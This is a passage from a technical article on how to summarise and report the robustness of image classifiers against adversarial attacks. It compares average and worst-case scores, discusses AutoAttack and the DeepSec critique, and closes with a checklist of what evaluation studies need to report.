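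The crossing point depends on the dataset and the attacker. It is about 0.97 for the mixed attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 for the pure attack on Fashion-MNIST. With the mixed attack on Fashion-MNIST, the lines never cross, because even targeted MIM succeeds on 57% of images against the undefended model.

These comparisons also assume that every image is attacked. If only a fraction *r* of inputs are adversarial, a model's overall accuracy is *p*<sub>d</sub>(1 − *r*α). For pure untargeted MIM on CIFAR-10, the eight-network defence gives higher overall accuracy than no defence only when *r* exceeds about 0.34. The defence could still be worthwhile at a lower *r* if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake or a false alarm.

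### Average, worst attack and worst case per input

A study with several attacks can summarise their results in at least three ways. Suppose there are *m* attacks and attack *i* has success rate α<sub>i</sub>.

- The *average over attacks* is 1 − (α₁ + … + α<sub>m</sub>)/*m*.
- The *worst single attack* gives 1 − max α<sub>i</sub>.
- The *worst case per input* counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it.

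The average score across attacks is never lower than the score against the worst single attack, which is never lower than the worst-case score per input. If two attacks each fool a model on five of ten images, the average and the worst-single-attack score are both 50%. The per-input score is 50% if both attacks succeed on the same five images and zero if they have no images in common.

Success rates alone only bound the worst case per input. At best, every weaker attack succeeds only on images that the strongest attack also fools. At worst, no two attacks succeed on the same image:

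$$1 - \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i \alpha_i\Big) \;\le\; \text{accuracy per input} \;\le\; 1 - \max_i \alpha_i$$

The success rates of the six pure untargeted attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 model sum to 244%, so the bound puts its robustness anywhere from 0% to 38%. For the eight-network defence, the rates sum to 30%, so the range is 70% to 90%. The true values are probably near the upper ends, because all the attacks used the same kind of substitute and four of them follow very similar gradients. The defence does better under untargeted attack anywhere in these ranges, since it would classify at least 53% of all images correctly once clean accuracy is included, compared with at most 35% for the undefended model.

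The bound leaves out the targeted attacks because the paper counts a targeted example as a success only if it reached the target class. A targeted example that produced a different wrong label would also break the model in the per-input sense, but the published rates omit it.

Two defences can rank differently depending on whether we average over attacks or take the worst case. The table uses the CIFAR-10 deltas from *Besting the Black-Box*, where Mahmood and colleagues chose the strongest attack of each type for each defence. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

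| Defence | Pure | Mixed | Boundary search | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Eight-network barrier zone | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The barrier zone has the better average because two of the three columns are transfer attacks, which it resists well, but adversarial training has the better worst case. An attacker who can make enough queries would choose the boundary search, so the average would mislead a defender who expects such an attacker.

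### AutoAttack and the DeepSec critique

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, measures the worst case for each image across three white-box attacks and Square. It counts an image as robust only if the model labels it correctly after all four attacks, so each attack needs to run only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Adding a weak attack can lower the robustness score but cannot raise it. The standard version includes targeted attacks, but any wrong label counts as a success, so including them does not make the model look more robust.

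A transfer study can count an attack on an image as successful if any combination of substitute model and algorithm works. The resulting success rate describes an attacker who can submit several versions of each image and needs only one to work. An attacker who can submit only one version of each image has to choose a method in advance, so the success rate of the strongest single attack describes that attacker better.

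DeepSec was a platform for comparing many attacks and defences under uniform conditions. In *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019), Carlini objected that it scored each defence by its average over attacks instead of by its performance against the most effective one. A defence that always stops nine weak attacks and always fails against a tenth averages 90%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth will always succeed.

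Carlini's other two objections were that some of DeepSec's implementations were faulty and that it crafted its attacks on undefended models. Crafting attacks this way makes DeepSec's test of defences a transfer test, which can fairly measure resistance to an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, but not to one who adapts to it.

### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

The strongest attack can also change with the perturbation budget. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss function, the random start and the optimiser. They recombined these parts into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and tested them on seven datasets of images, phishing websites, network intrusions and malware. They found that no attack was the strongest at every budget.

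They therefore compare each attack with a theoretical one, the *Pareto Ensemble Attack*. At each budget *b*, it takes the lowest accuracy that any attack in the collection achieves:

$$A_{\text{PEA}}(b) = \min_{i}\, A_i(b)$$

The lower envelope takes the lowest value among the individual attacks' curves at each budget. The area between an attack's curve and the envelope measures how far the attack falls short overall. The budget can also include computing time, weighted by how much the attacker cares about speed.

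The Pareto Ensemble Attack takes the minimum accuracy over a whole set of images, so it chooses one method per budget, whereas AutoAttack chooses the best method for each image. Choosing among the same 576 attacks for each image could lower the measured accuracy further.

In the MNIST results, an attack's rank depends heavily on the measure used to summarize its performance. Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks by the budget they needed to push accuracy below 1%. Of 192 attacks under the L2 norm, C&W came 69th. DeepFool and FAB, one of AutoAttack's components, came 136th and 137th because they never got below 1%. Yet both reduced accuracy steeply with almost no perturbation, and their curves were among the best in the plot. A ranking by the area between the curves would reflect this early drop.

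All these tests were white-box and untargeted, and Sheatsley and colleagues left transfer to later work. A study could build the same kind of envelope from transfer success rates, but the best attack might be quite different, since very small perturbations tend to transfer poorly.

### When is an average legitimate?

An average is a good estimate when its weights match how often each kind of attack will occur. If half of the recorded attempts against a service are targeted, and the attackers use methods like MIM, then *q* = 0.5 gives a reasonable forecast of 61.5% defence accuracy for the undefended CIFAR-10 model. The forecast holds only while attackers behave the same way. Those who learn which attacks work will use them more often, which moves accuracy towards the worst case.

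The weights may also need to reflect harm. In the pure attack, untargeted MIM succeeded on 62% of images and targeted MIM on 15%. With equal numbers of attempts, the targeted attacks would do more total harm if each success were more than about four times as damaging as an untargeted one. Making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign could easily be that much more damaging. A security team might then care most about the targeted rate, even though it is lower, and should report it separately.

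Averages over repeated training runs are also useful, because they estimate how one attack performs when the substitute's random initialization varies. An average over victim models estimates how well an attack works when the attacker does not know which of the listed models is in use. A study can report both without averaging strong attacks with weak ones.

None of this applies when researchers choose the mix of attacks for convenience. If a test has six targeted and six untargeted attacks only because the researchers ran each algorithm once in each mode, then *q* = 0.5, but the result can't be used to predict anything about real attackers.

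### How benchmarks handle unequal budgets, iterations and victims

Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the perturbation budget and against the number of iterations or queries, rather than reporting single scores, for 15 attacks and 16 models. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate than the PGD version at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). A study that tested only one of these budgets could not have shown that the ranking depends on the budget.

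For attacks with a fixed budget, they find the curve by searching for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. This works best if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. Transfer attacks may not meet this condition, since Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that a victim model can return to the correct label as an image moves farther in the same direction.

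The benchmark's transfer results also depend on how it pairs substitutes with victims. The table shows accuracy over all CIFAR-10 test images, and the last two columns show accuracy under BIM with a budget of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% |

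Under transfer attacks, the undefended model looks as robust as the model trained on PGD examples. Dong and colleagues used TRADES as the substitute for attacking every other CIFAR-10 model, and the PGD-trained model for attacking TRADES, because examples from the remaining models rarely fooled these two. These substitutes probably test the undefended model less severely than the robust ones, since Djilani and colleagues found that attacks from robust substitutes transfer poorly to ordinary models. A fairer comparison would attack each model from several substitutes and report the most successful attack.

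Errors on clean images also mask part of the difference between the models. Assuming the images each model already mislabelled stayed wrong under attack, the attack fooled the undefended model on about 24% of the images it had classified correctly, the PGD-trained model on 20% and TRADES on 15%.

Many attack papers test only a narrow choice of models. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, which introduced TA-Bench, addresses this by comparing more than 30 methods on 25 ImageNet models that serve as substitutes and victims. With that many pairings, a method is less likely to outperform others because its inventors picked a favourable pair.

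Wang and colleagues standardise the attack settings in their 2026 review, and most of the attacks build on MIM unless they replace the optimiser. Under these settings, several newer methods had lower success rates than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, averaged 52.7% in untargeted attacks. AdaMSI-FGM, published later, averaged 39.9%, and AI-FGTM averaged 36.3%, less than plain MIM at 38.3%. They blame comparisons that omit relevant baselines, such as papers that compare a new image transformation only with attacks that don't transform the image.

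Attacks with the same number of iterations can still require different amounts of computation. VMI-FGSM computes several gradients in each of its ten steps, while MIM computes one. Counting gradient computations, or including time in the budget as Sheatsley and colleagues do, would show this difference.

The review's averages also depend on its mix of victims. Including the substitute raises the average of the targeted attack SU from 3.4% to 10.8%. MIM and the translation-invariant method (TI) have almost equal untargeted averages, 38.3% and 38.8%, but MIM does better on the seven undefended victims (34.3% versus 31.1%) and TI does better on the five defended ones (37.7% versus 31.5%). Adding or removing a few defended models would change which attack appears stronger.

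Some of the apparent success on defended models may not come from the attacks. The adversarially trained victim mislabelled 39.7% of BIM's examples and 41.9% of VMI-FGSM's, although VMI-FGSM did far better on undefended models. Much of that 40% is probably error the model would make without an attack, which the review counts as success because it divides by all images. Including this roughly constant error in the average makes weak and strong attacks look more alike.

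### What a study has to report

A reader can interpret a robustness score, and compare it with another, only if the study states the following:

- the success rate for each algorithm and goal, before any averaging
- the weights in any combined score, including the targeted share, and the reason for choosing them
- how it selected the target classes, and whether a targeted attempt that causes a different error counts as a success
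- the images in the denominator, their number, and each victim's clean accuracy
- whether a rejected image counts for the attacker or the defender, both with and without an attack
- the norm and perturbation budget, and what happens to examples from C&W or similar attacks that exceed the budget
- the number of steps, gradient computations per step and submissions per image
- the architecture and training of every substitute and victim, the attacker's training-data share and the number of label queries
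- the result of the strongest single attack on each victim, and the worst case per input
- the outcome of every attack on every image, ideally as a public file, so that others can recalculate the score for a different mix
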